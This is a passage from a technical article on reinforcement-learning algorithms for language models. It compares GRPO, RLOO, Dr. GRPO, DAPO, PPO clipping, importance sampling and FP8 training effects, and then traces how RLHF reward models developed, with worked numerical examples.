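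In an example with no discounting, a three-step solution fails. The critic estimates a 0.30 chance of success at the start and 0.60 after a sensible first step. An arithmetic slip in the second step lowers the estimate to 0.20, and the final answer earns a reward of 0.

| Step | Change in prediction | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible set-up | 0.30 to 0.60 | +0.30 | +0.05 | −0.30 |
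| Arithmetic slip | 0.60 to 0.20 | −0.40 | −0.50 | −0.60 |
| Wrong answer | 0.20 to 0 | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 |

Setting λ = 1 penalizes the good first step for the later mistake, as REINFORCE would, while setting λ = 0 credits the step, but only because the critic estimated its value correctly.

Schulman and colleagues tested the trade-off on simulated control tasks. Learning to balance a pole on a cart was fastest with λ between 0.92 and 0.98, and a biped learned to run best with λ between 0.96 and 0.99. Relying on the critic alone, with λ = 0, gave too much bias and poor results.

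These settings don't carry over easily to long texts. With λ = 0.95 and no discounting, an error 100 tokens later has a weight of about 0.006, so the final reward reaches early tokens almost entirely through the critic's predictions. But a good critic for text is hard to get. Shen and colleagues write that it has to be about as large as the policy, which roughly doubles memory and computation, and that it becomes unstable when rewards are sparse or binary. They describe one attempted fix, VAPO (2025), which pretrains the critic, trains the policy and the critic with separate values of λ, and adjusts the policy's λ to the response length.

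### Using other responses as the baseline

A language model can answer the same prompt many times, whereas a robot usually cannot retry from the same physical state. The average reward of the model's answers estimates the expected reward for that prompt without a second network.

REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) compares each response with the average of the others. For G responses with rewards $R_1, \ldots, R_G$, the advantage is

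$$\hat A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G-1} \sum_{j \neq i} R_j$$

Leaving out the response's own reward keeps the baseline independent of the response, as the proof requires. *Back to Basics* (2024) brought the method to language models and reported better results with it than with PPO, which uses a critic.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese developer DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeekMath work, subtracts the mean of the whole group and then divides by the group's standard deviation:

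$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Suppose two of eight responses are correct and earn 1, while the rest earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75}$, or about 0.433.

| Calculation | Correct response | Incorrect response |
|---|---|---|
| Reward minus group mean | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| GRPO: the same, divided by 0.433 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| RLOO: reward minus mean of the other seven | 0.86 | −0.29 |

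Including the response's own reward in the group mean only shrinks every advantage by the same factor, here 7/8, even though it seems to break the rule about baselines (proved in Bay and Yearick, 2026, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*). A slightly higher learning rate makes up for this. It can't make up for dividing by the standard deviation, because that divisor varies from prompt to prompt.

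Group methods avoid the memory a critic needs but require more sampling. They reduce the noise from differences between prompts, but they don't address credit assignment because they give every token in a response the same advantage. A critic can work with a single response per prompt, and Huang, Liu and Chen (2026) report in *Towards Better Training Signal* that a critic-based method limited to one response per prompt was competitive with GRPO.

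### Groups in which every response gets the same reward

If all eight responses are wrong or all eight are right, each reward equals the mean (0 or 1), so every advantage is 0. GRPO's formula then becomes 0/0, and according to Shen and colleagues, the software either adds a small constant to the divisor or skips the group. The group takes as much computation as any other but doesn't change the parameters.

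When the model solves a prompt with probability p, a group of G responses is unanimous with probability

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

If each answer to a problem is independently correct with probability p, a group of G answers is unanimous (all correct or all wrong) with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For G = 8, that is under 1% at p = 0.5 but 66% at p = 0.05. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to measured success rates on the 215,608 problems of the Big-Math dataset and found that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous.

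Bigger groups help on hard prompts, but they take a lot of compute. Bay and Yearick calculate that GRPO needs 11 responses to get 95% of the gradient it would have with unlimited responses if the model solves the prompt half of the time, and 69 if the model solves it 5% of the time.

DAPO (2025), a variant of GRPO, instead uses dynamic sampling, which discards unanimous groups and keeps sampling new prompts until the batch is full of mixed ones. If 44% of groups are unanimous, this requires sampling about 1.8 times as many groups as the batch holds. Shen and colleagues describe alternatives that need less computation, such as GRESO, which uses a prompt's past rewards to predict whether it is worth sampling. NGRPO adds an imaginary response with the maximum reward when calculating advantages, so that a group of failures still gets negative advantages.

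Discarding groups also introduces a bias. If the model solves a prompt 5% of the time, on average about 15% of the responses in the mixed groups of eight are correct, because the many groups with no correct response have been discarded. The baseline is therefore too high, and a correct response gets too little credit. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) analyses this effect and shows that dividing by the standard deviation rescales the bias but does not remove it.

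### Does dividing by the standard deviation do harm?

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that dividing by the group's standard deviation gives very easy and very hard prompts extra weight, which they call a difficulty bias. A group with one correct response out of eight has a standard deviation of 0.33, against 0.5 for an even split, so the division leaves it with larger advantages. Their alternative, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), leaves the division out. Its advantages are the ones in the first row of the table above, which makes it RLOO with a different learning rate.

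It is easy to overstate this bias. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, claims that GRPO gives most emphasis to prompts that are almost decided and little to contested ones. This is true of individual responses: the lone correct response out of eight has a normalised advantage of 2.65, whereas in an even split the advantages are only 1 and −1. But it is not true of the group's total update. For pass-or-fail rewards, Bay and Yearick show that this update is

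$$g = \sigma\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-)$$

where $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ are the average log-probability gradients of the correct and the incorrect responses. Without the division, σ becomes σ². If the difference between the gradients is equally large, an even split counts 1.5 times as much as a one-in-eight group with GRPO, and 2.3 times as much with Dr. GRPO. Contested prompts lead in both cases, and the division only narrows the gap.

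The division effectively changes what training maximizes. Dr. GRPO raises the average success rate. With large groups, GRPO raises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, a result Bay and Yearick credit to Thrampoulidis and colleagues. A gain of one percentage point at p = 0.05 then counts about 2.3 times as much as the same gain at p = 0.5. The arcsine also gives extra weight to gains on prompts that the model nearly always solves, which is harder to justify.

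Dr. GRPO gives less weight than GRPO to a hard prompt with one correct response, but Lambert points out that such a prompt may be exactly what the model should learn from. Bay and Yearick compared the two methods in a simulation without a language model, where each of 6,000 prompts had only an adjustable success probability. GRPO improved the hardest prompts, while Dr. GRPO stalled on them. This supports Lambert's point, though the simulation leaves out how training a real model on one prompt affects its performance on others.

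The learning rate also complicates comparisons between the methods. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that leaving out the division shrinks the advantages nearly threefold when one response in eight is correct. Two runs with the same learning rate may therefore differ partly because their steps differ in size.

### Dividing by the length of the response

GRPO's loss also divides each response's total by its length in tokens, although the derivation of the policy gradient contains no such division. If two wrong responses both have an advantage of −0.58, each token gets a push of −0.0058 in a 100-token response but only −0.00058 in a 1,000-token one. The update therefore discourages long wrong responses less per token than short ones. Among correct responses, it encourages short ones more per token.

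DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning without example solutions, wrote increasingly long responses during training, and many people took this as a sign that it was learning to reason at length. Liu and colleagues suspected that the loss caused some of the growth. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on competition mathematics with GRPO, which divides the loss by response length, and with Dr. GRPO, which divides it by a constant. Responses grew longer under both methods while the reward was rising. After the reward levelled off, they kept growing under GRPO but largely stopped growing under Dr. GRPO. Dr. GRPO's incorrect responses were also much shorter in tests, with no overall loss of accuracy.

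Dr. GRPO drops both divisions at once, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the length division. However, *RL in Name Only?* (2025) also found that GRPO lengthens incorrect responses, as does a method based on supervised fine-tuning when trained on both successes and failures. Liu and colleagues also found the length division in all five open-source PPO implementations they checked, although PPO's published formula doesn't contain it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining code, where it is harmless because all texts have the same length.

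Response length depends on more than this bias. In the *GRPO-VPS* (2026) experiments, responses grew longer in Gemma models, which started out very terse, and shorter in Qwen Math models, which started out repetitive. Some findings made with GRPO also hold without the bias. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on correct responses with training on incorrect ones and found the same trends after removing the bias.

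As *λ-GRPO* (2025) explains, DAPO instead gives every token in every response equal weight, regardless of response length. Shen and colleagues note that removing the length division makes Dr. GRPO's gradients noisier.

### Credit for single steps

Even with baselines and groups, there is still only one number for a whole response, which may be thousands of tokens long, or for an agent's session with hundreds of tool calls. Several methods try to identify which parts of the response or session helped.

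A step-level reward model, usually called a process reward model, scores each intermediate step of a solution. It is trained on labels for individual steps, which take much more work to collect than a check on the final answer. Lambert describes how GRPO can use these scores by normalising them and setting each step's advantage to the sum of the normalised scores from the steps that follow, which is again reward-to-go.

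Training favors padded solutions if the reward is the sum of the step scores. If every step that looks sound scores 0.9, a twenty-step solution receives 18 and an equally good five-step solution receives 4.5. Rewarding each step by the change in the predicted chance of success avoids this, because the changes add up to the final result minus the starting prediction, however many steps there are. Schulman and colleagues discuss this construction as reward shaping and show that it leaves the advantages unchanged.

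*GRPO-VPS*, by Shen and colleagues, builds on the same idea without a separate reward model. The method cuts the response into segments and, at each boundary, calculates the probability the policy assigns to the known correct answer. A segment that raises this probability counts as progress. This adds little computation, since the policy only scores the known answer and doesn't generate one. But the method needs a reference answer, and it measures the policy's own confidence, which a persuasive mistake could also shift.

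One can also estimate the value of a partial solution by finishing it several times and averaging the rewards. The estimate is unbiased and needs no critic, but it takes a lot of sampling. Assigning credit within one response by sampling eight continuations from each of twenty steps takes about as much generation as eighty full responses. Even then, if the true success rate is 0.5, an estimate from eight continuations has a standard deviation of 0.18, and the difference between two such estimates has a standard deviation of 0.25. That is too noisy to reliably detect a step that raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.6.

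TreeRPO (2025) grows a tree of continuations from intermediate steps and compares sibling branches, so it uses the same text both to estimate values and to train the policy. SPO (2025) gives each longer segment a single advantage, so it has fewer points to evaluate but assigns credit less precisely.

Other methods use a language model to get a signal for each token. PRIME (2025) trains a second language model on final results alone and rewards each token by how much more probable it is under that model than under a fixed reference model. This avoids the need to label individual steps but requires training another network alongside the policy. A simpler method, which Shen and colleagues (2025) call HighEnt, applies the update only to the small fraction of tokens where the policy was most uncertain. In their experiments, this matched or beat training on all tokens, while training only on the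 most predictable tokens made results worse. This suggests that much of a response contributes little to the useful gradient, although uncertainty only shows where the policy had a real choice, not whether it chose well.

A stronger model can act as a teacher on the policy's own responses. A typical signal for each token is the difference between two log-probabilities:

$$r_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

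If the policy samples "5" with probability 0.3 and the teacher assigns it 0.9, the token's reward is about +1.1. If the policy samples "23" with probability 0.1 and the teacher assigns it 0.001, the reward is about −4.6. One pass through the teacher scores every token in the response, so the policy gets detailed feedback even when every answer in a group is wrong.

Maximizing this signal alone would make the policy copy the teacher, including its mistakes, and would penalize correct solutions to which the teacher assigns low probability. Hybrid methods therefore keep the task's reward and add the teacher's signal to GRPO's advantage, or use it elsewhere in the update. Shen and colleagues caution that the signal depends on the quality of the policy's responses and on stable updates. They also note that nobody has systematically studied how methods that change the reward interact with methods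 that change the sampling, so gains from separate experiments may not be additive.

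## How far can a model be moved on responses it has already sampled?

Sampling is the slow part of training, and REINFORCE uses each response only once, so developers usually take several updates on each batch before sampling again. After the first update, the responses come from a slightly older model than the one being trained, so REINFORCE's gradient estimate is no longer right on average.

### Reweighting old samples

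Let $\pi_{\text{old}}$ be the model that sampled the responses and $\pi_\theta$ the current one. Multiplying and dividing by the old probability turns the objective into an average over the old model's samples:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(y) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\, \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}\, R(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\big[\rho(y)\, R(y)\big]$$

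The fraction ρ(y) is called the importance ratio. If the old model gave a response a probability of 0.10 and the current model gives it 0.12, the ratio is 1.2. Each copy of that response in the batch gets a weight of 1.2, because the current model would produce it 1.2 times as often. The gradient is the REINFORCE gradient with ρ(y) as an extra weight, and at the first update every ratio is 1. The estimate stays unbiased however much the two models differ, as long as the old model gives a nonzero probability to every response the current model can produce.

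Weighting each response by its probability ratio also makes the gradient estimate very noisy, because a response's ratio is the product of its tokens' ratios. If each of 1,000 tokens has a ratio of 1.001, the response has a ratio of about 2.7, and if each has 0.999, it has about 0.37. The first response counts about seven times as much as the second, although no token's probability has changed by more than about 0.1%.

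Random differences between the models accumulate too. Suppose each token's ratio varies around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.05, regardless of the preceding text. The average of ρ² is then $1.0025^T$ for a response of T tokens, which is 1.3 for 100 tokens, 12 for 1,000 and about 22,000 for 4,000. Dividing the number of old samples by this average gives a rough estimate of the equivalent number of fresh samples. A thousand old responses of 1,000 tokens each would be equivalent to about 80 fresh ones. At 4,000 tokens, a handful of responses with huge ratios would dominate the update.

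### One ratio per token

The usual remedy is to weight each token by its own ratio and ignore the others:

$$L(\theta) = J(\theta_{\text{old}}) + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\Big[\sum_t r_t(\theta)\, A_t\Big], \qquad r_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $A_t$ is the token's advantage under the old model. The expression no longer contains a product of a thousand ratios, so the noise stays manageable.

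On-policy REINFORCE gives the same gradient whether the action is the whole response or a single token, because the response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. The two choices give different gradients once the probability ratios between the current model and the model that sampled the response differ from 1. For example, if a response has two tokens with ratios of 1.2 and 0.5, the sequence-level method weights both tokens by the product, 0.6, while the token-level method weights them by 1.2 and 0.5.

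The token-level weights are biased because they leave out the ratios of the other tokens in the response. The earlier tokens' ratios would correct for how often the current model reaches the token's context, and the later tokens' ratios for how it would continue after that token. Without these corrections, L(θ) treats the contexts and continuations as if they still came from the old model.

### Trust regions

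This assumption is harmless for small steps. L has the same value and the same gradient as J at the old parameters, so a small enough step that raises L also raises J. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, asked how large the step can be. Their answer uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

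$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p(a) \log \frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

It is 0 for identical distributions and about 0.02 when the probabilities of two actions go from 0.5 each to 0.6 and 0.4. They proved that

$$J(\theta) \ge L(\theta) - C \max_s D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)\big), \qquad C = \frac{4 \epsilon \gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where ε is the largest advantage in absolute value and γ the discount factor. At the old parameters the divergence is 0 and the right-hand side equals J. Any step that raises the right-hand side must therefore raise J by at least as much, so an algorithm that maximizes it at every step can never make the policy worse.

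The guarantee is far too cautious to use directly. With γ = 0.99 and advantages no larger than 1, C is 39,600, and Schulman and colleagues acknowledge that a penalty of this size would make the steps very small. Language models are normally trained without discounting (γ = 1), which makes the formula divide by zero. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) restates the bound for language models by comparing the two models' distributions over responses to the same prompt, and adds that it holds with the KL divergence taken in either direction.

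Trust region policy optimization (TRPO) drops the penalty and maximizes L subject to a limit δ on the KL divergence. In theory, the limit should hold in every state, but that would require an enormous number of constraints, so TRPO limits the average KL divergence over the sampled states. The proof does not cover this version, but in experiments it usually improved the policy steadily with little tuning, both on simulated robots that learned to swim, hop and walk and on Atari games played from screen images.

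### The clip in PPO

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) replaces TRPO's constraint with a rule inside the objective. For each token, *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) maximizes

$$\min\big(r_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(r_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)$$

The clip function returns $r_t$ unchanged if it is inside the range, and the nearer endpoint otherwise. The width of the range is now set by ε. *Towards Full Pipeline FP8 Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.2 as a typical value. For advantages of +1 and −1, the rule gives the following results.

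| Ratio | Advantage | Unclipped | Clipped | Minimum | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | +1 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | None |
| 1.3 | −1 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −1.3 | Pushes the probability down |
| 0.7 | +1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | Pushes the probability up |
| 0.7 | −1 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 | None |

At a ratio of 1.3, a token's probability has risen by 30%, more than the permitted 20%. If its advantage is positive, its term is clipped to 1.2 times the advantage, which is constant, so the token contributes no gradient. If its advantage is negative, the token should have become less probable, and taking the minimum keeps the gradient that lowers its probability.

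The clip removes the incentive to move a token's ratio outside the range, but it does not keep the ratio inside. All tokens share the same parameters, so updates for other tokens can push a ratio from 1.2 to 1.3 or beyond, and the clip does not bring it back.

The limit also affects rare tokens more than common ones. A token with a probability of 0.9 can never reach a ratio of 1.2, because its probability can't exceed 1. A token that starts at 0.01 stops receiving a gradient once its probability passes 0.012, even if it began the one correct solution in the batch. DAPO, the GRPO variant that discards unanimous groups, raises the upper limit to 1.28 to encourage exploration.

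At the first update on a batch, every ratio is 1, so the clip has no effect. PPO and GRPO, which uses the same clip, are therefore REINFORCE with a baseline when they take only one update per batch.

### Other places to put the limit

PPO does not limit the size of the correction in the table's second row. At a ratio of 5 and an advantage of −1, the token's gradient has a weight of 5. Huang and colleagues argue that the product of ratio and advantage determines how hard each token is pushed, so their method, ACPO, clips this product to between −α and α. They report better accuracy in all eight matched comparisons on Qwen models, by 1.6 to 4.0 percentage points over PPO and 0.6 to 1.5 over GRPO. The gains compare each run's best result, which favors methods whose scores fluctuate. ACPO also loses a safeguard that PPO has, because it stops correcting a bad token once the token's probability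 has grown enough to push the product below −α.

Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO, 2025) goes back to using one ratio for the whole response, but takes the geometric mean of the token ratios instead of their product. A response of 1,000 tokens at 1.001 each therefore has a ratio of 1.001 instead of 2.7. GSPO clips this ratio, so once a response reaches the limit, all its tokens lose their gradient together. One token with a ratio of 3 among 999 unchanged ones moves the mean only to about 1.001, whereas PPO would drop that token's gradient if its advantage were positive. Because a mean over a thousand tokens hardly moves, the permitted range has to be much narrower than 0.2.

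CISPO, which the Chinese developer MiniMax introduced with its M1 model in 2025, keeps one ratio per token but clips only the weight that the ratio gives to the token's update. With a cap of 1.2, a token with a ratio of 1.3 and a positive advantage still has its probability pushed up, with a weight of 1.2, whereas under PPO it would contribute nothing. This protects rare but useful tokens, but it also removes the limit past which PPO stops pushing a token's probability up.

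### Two engines, two sets of probabilities

Even new samples can be off-policy. Training software usually generates text with an inference engine, such as vLLM or SGLang, and computes gradients with a separate training system, such as FSDP or Megatron-LM. Both load the same parameters, but they round numbers and order their calculations differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The text therefore comes from a policy $\pi_{\text{sampler}}$ that differs slightly from the $\pi_{\text{old}}$ in PPO's formula.

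Truncated importance sampling (TIS) corrects for this with a second ratio, which multiplies each token's PPO term:

$$w_t = \min\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{sampler}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},\; C\right)$$

The cap C, usually 2, limits the noise from tokens to which the sampler assigned very low probability, but it introduces some bias. A related method, masked importance sampling, corrects at the sequence level.

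Asynchronous training deliberately accepts a wider gap to keep the hardware busy. In a synchronous system, training waits for the longest response in the batch, and the training hardware sits idle. In an asynchronous system, the sampling machines keep generating with older parameters while the training machines update, so responses may be several updates old when they arrive. The kinds of ratio that correct for the difference between engines can also correct for this staleness, but the ratios are further from 1 and the corrections are noisier. M2PO (2025), a method for stale data, monitors the average squared log-ratio across the batch to detect extreme updates.

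Low precision is another source of mismatch. Models commonly train in BF16, a 16-bit number format. The 8-bit format FP8 speeds up generation by about 30% and, in tests by Chen and colleagues, the training computation by up to 50%. Because FP8 can represent few distinct values, software first rescales the numbers to fit its range. Using a single scale for a whole array is fastest, but one outlier then makes the rounding of all the other numbers coarser. Separate scales for each row or small block are more accurate.

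Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics with GRPO, using TIS throughout. Sampling in FP8 did no visible harm as long as training stayed in BF16. When training used FP8 too, the model began to produce garbled text, typically after about 100 steps.

The garbled responses multiplied because PPO's clipping often dropped the gradients that would have suppressed them. Only 6.64% of these responses had positive advantages, so training should have suppressed nearly all of them. But while rounding errors in a single probability were small, errors in the ratio of two probabilities were 1.7 to 2.9 times as large. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.010 under both the old and the current model, and rounding turns these into 0.0115 and 0.009. The ratio should be 1 but comes out as 0.78. If the token belongs to a garbled response with a negative advantage, PPO drops the gradient as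 if the token's probability had already fallen far enough.

Reducing the lower clipping limit from 0.8 to 0.6 prevented the breakdown, which supports this explanation, but rewards stayed lower and responses shorter than in BF16 training. The final method, calibrated clipping, runs the batch through the model in BF16 every 20 steps. It sets the lower limit so that FP8 training clips the same share of negative-advantage tokens as BF16 would, then adjusts the upper limit to restore the balance between positive and negative updates. The table gives average scores on eight reasoning benchmarks at each run's best checkpoint.

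| Training | Sampling | Ordinary clip | Calibrated clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | BF16 | 57.6 | |
| BF16 | FP8 | 58.2 | |
| FP8, one scale per array | FP8 | 46.1 | 55.9 |
| FP8, one scale per row | FP8 | 47.0 | 56.5 |
| FP8, one scale per block | FP8 | 54.1 | 58.6 |

Low-precision sampling is unlikely to improve a model, so the 0.6-point advantage in the second row suggests that differences of about a point are noise. The drops of around 11 points from coarse FP8 training are too large to be noise. The recovery was less complete in a second experiment, which trained a 14-billion-parameter model with DAPO and tested it on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. BF16 scored 50.9, FP8 training scored between 35.7 and 41.6, and calibrated clipping scored between 46.5 and 47.9. Since every run used TIS, neither experiment shows how much TIS contributed.

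### Which parts are necessary?

PPO's safeguards were developed for robotics and games, where a policy starts out nearly random and one bad update can ruin it. *Back to Basics*, the 2024 paper that favored leave-one-out REINFORCE over PPO, argued that simpler methods may be enough for language models, because pretraining makes them strong policies from the start and their gradients have different noise properties from those of typical reinforcement learning agents.

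Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?* by removing parts of GRPO. They trained three small instruction-tuned models on 1,800 grade-school mathematics problems, with eight responses of up to 512 tokens per prompt. A correct answer earned 1 point and the right format earned 0.1. Their simplified algorithm, RGRA, keeps GRPO's group advantage and its penalty for straying from the starting model but drops the ratios and the clip. Other variants ignored negative advantages or replaced the advantage with the raw reward. Another, RAFT, fine-tuned the model on the best response to each prompt. The averages below are percentages over five English mathematics benchmarks.

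| Method | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.8 | 32.8 | 17.2 |
| GRPO | 25.6 | 37.3 | 20.1 |
| RGRA: no ratios or clip | 26.5 | 38.3 | 20.2 |
| GRPO, positive advantages only | 17.0 | 35.7 | 19.8 |
| RAFT | 8.7 | 36.0 | 19.0 |
| Raw reward, no baseline | 22.6 | 30.9 | 19.0 |

Across nine benchmarks and three models, RGRA beat GRPO in 17 of 27 comparisons, lost nine and tied one. The clip therefore brought no visible benefit in this setting, but the results don't establish that RGRA is the better algorithm. Even if the comparisons were independent, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in six, and on one benchmark, AMC23, a difference of 2.5 points is a single problem.

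They may not show more than that, because the list of training settings omits GRPO's clip range and its number of updates per batch. If GRPO made one update per batch, its ratios were all 1 apart from any engine mismatch, so clipping had no effect and the two algorithms were nearly the same.

Carrino and colleagues also call negative feedback indispensable, which is too strong, because RAFT and positive-only training both improved the 1.5B model by about three points. The smallest model does fit the claim, since its rewards and response lengths collapsed within 20 steps under both methods. But the best of eight responses to a hard prompt may still be wrong, which could also explain RAFT's failure. The evidence for a baseline looks stronger, since training on the raw reward left the 1.5B model worse than before.

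The FP8 experiments, by contrast, suggest that clipping matters. Chen and colleagues used a context of 16,000 tokens and split each batch of 256 into four smaller batches, so the later updates used stale responses. Whether training broke down depended only on the lower clipping limit. When they replaced GRPO with CISPO, which keeps the gradients that PPO would drop, training in row-scaled FP8 collapsed after about 300 steps. Clipping therefore seems dispensable for short, fresh responses from a small model, but much less so when responses are long, stale or numerically noisy. A direct test would train the same model with and without clipping while varying the number of updates per batch.

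## How are language models trained from preferences and checked answers?

A policy-gradient update needs a number for each sampled response, and the calculation is the same wherever that number comes from. For about a decade, researchers have trained language models with the same loop: sample responses, score them, turn the scores into advantages and update the model. The scores first came from a text-matching formula, then from a network trained on human judgements. Developers now also use automatic checks of answers and, for open-ended tasks, other language models.

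### Translation metrics as rewards

*Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) used REINFORCE to train small networks to translate, write headlines and caption images. Researchers usually trained such networks to predict the next word of a human reference text, then judged them by a metric such as BLEU, which counts the short word sequences that a translation shares with a reference. During that training, the networks never continued their own text, and the loss did not depend on the metric. With REINFORCE, a network learns from its own complete outputs, and the reward can be BLEU itself.

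REINFORCE failed when it started from a random network because, with a vocabulary of around 10,000 words or more, random sentences almost never get a useful score. Ranzato and colleagues' algorithm, MIXER, starts with ordinary training on the references. It then uses REINFORCE to train the last two or three words of each sentence, and extends that portion in steps until it covers the whole sentence. Today's language models avoid this problem because they are pretrained first.

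MIXER raised the BLEU score for German-to-English translation from 17.7 to 20.7. A rival method that fed the network its own words but kept the word-by-word loss reached 20.1, so most of the gain may have come from training on the network's own words rather than from the reward. The reward made more difference for headlines, where MIXER raised the score on another metric, ROUGE-2, from 13.0 to 16.2, while the rival method lowered it to 12.2. But training on one metric can lower the score on another, even when both count overlapping words. A headline model trained on ROUGE scored only 5.8 on BLEU, compared with 8.2 after ordinary training and 9.3 when BLEU was the reward.

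### From comparisons to a reward model

For most requests to a chat assistant, no formula measures quality well. People can judge the responses, but reinforcement learning needs far more judgements than it is practical to collect. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained a second network, the reward model, to predict human judgements and used its predictions as the reward.

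They showed people pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which was better. They chose comparisons because people found it much easier to be consistent about these than about absolute scores. To turn comparisons into numbers, they used the Bradley-Terry formula, which for two responses to a prompt reads

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

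Here r is the reward model's output, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If two responses have rewards of 2 and 1, the formula predicts that people prefer the better one 73% of the time. A difference of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible, using the loss

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

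where $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the other one. Adding the same constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so comparisons can't determine where zero is. This doesn't matter for the policy, because a baseline would remove the constant anyway.

On eight simulated robotics tasks, training on 700 comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips, for which no reward function existed, from 900 comparisons collected in under an hour. Christiano and colleagues kept collecting comparisons as the policy changed. When all the comparisons came from the start of training instead, a Pong player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and its rallies went on indefinitely.

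*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied the idea to text, with people choosing the best of four continuations. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, then trained models to summarize Reddit posts, using a dataset of about 65,000 comparisons. People preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. Some of the improvement came from length, because the trained models wrote longer summaries. After a correction for length, people still preferred the summaries of a larger, 6.7-billion-parameter model about 65% of the time.

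*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to general requests. OpenAI called the resulting models InstructGPT. The researchers first fine-tuned GPT-3 on example responses written by about 40 contractors. The contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, which gave between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt for training the reward model. When the researchers shuffled the pairs from all prompts together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass because pairs from the same prompt overlap so much. They prevented this by keeping all the pairs for one prompt in the same batch. Finally, they used PPO to train the fine-tuned model to maximize the reward model's score.

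Contractors preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% of the time if GPT-3's prompt included examples of good behavior. On tasks such as summarization, where the response should contain only information from the prompt, 21% of InstructGPT's responses contained made-up information, compared with 41% of GPT-3's. Reinforcement learning accounts for only part of these gains. Fine-tuning on the example responses alone produced better results than GPT-3 with a good prompt, and PPO improved them further.

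The reward model predicted the choices of contractors outside its training data 69.6% of the time, close to the 72.6% rate at which contractors agreed with one another. If they chose independently, that agreement rate implies that even a perfect model of their preferences would match an individual choice only 73% to 84% of the time. PPO made the language model worse at some standard language benchmarks. Mixing in updates on pretraining text greatly reduced these declines without making the responses less popular with the contractors.

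### The KL penalty and its optimum

A reward model is only reliable on responses similar to those it was trained on. Developers therefore subtract a charge for moving away from a reference model, usually the fine-tuned model from which reinforcement learning starts:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The logarithm, averaged over the policy's own responses, is the policy's KL divergence from the reference model, and β sets the weight of this penalty. Stiennon and colleagues use the KL penalty to keep the policy close to text that the reward model can score accurately, and to discourage the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of response.

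The logarithm is a sum over tokens, so software can apply the penalty to each token separately. If the policy samples a token with probability 0.4 and the reference model gives it 0.2, the penalty at β = 0.1 is 0.1 × log 2, or about 0.07. The penalized reward depends directly on θ, whereas the derivation of the policy gradient assumed that the reward did not. This dependence adds the term $-\beta\, \mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta]$ to the gradient, but the term is zero for the same reason that a baseline doesn't change the expected gradient. Software can therefore treat the penalty as a constant when computing the gradient.

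We can work out exactly which policy maximizes the penalized reward. Define

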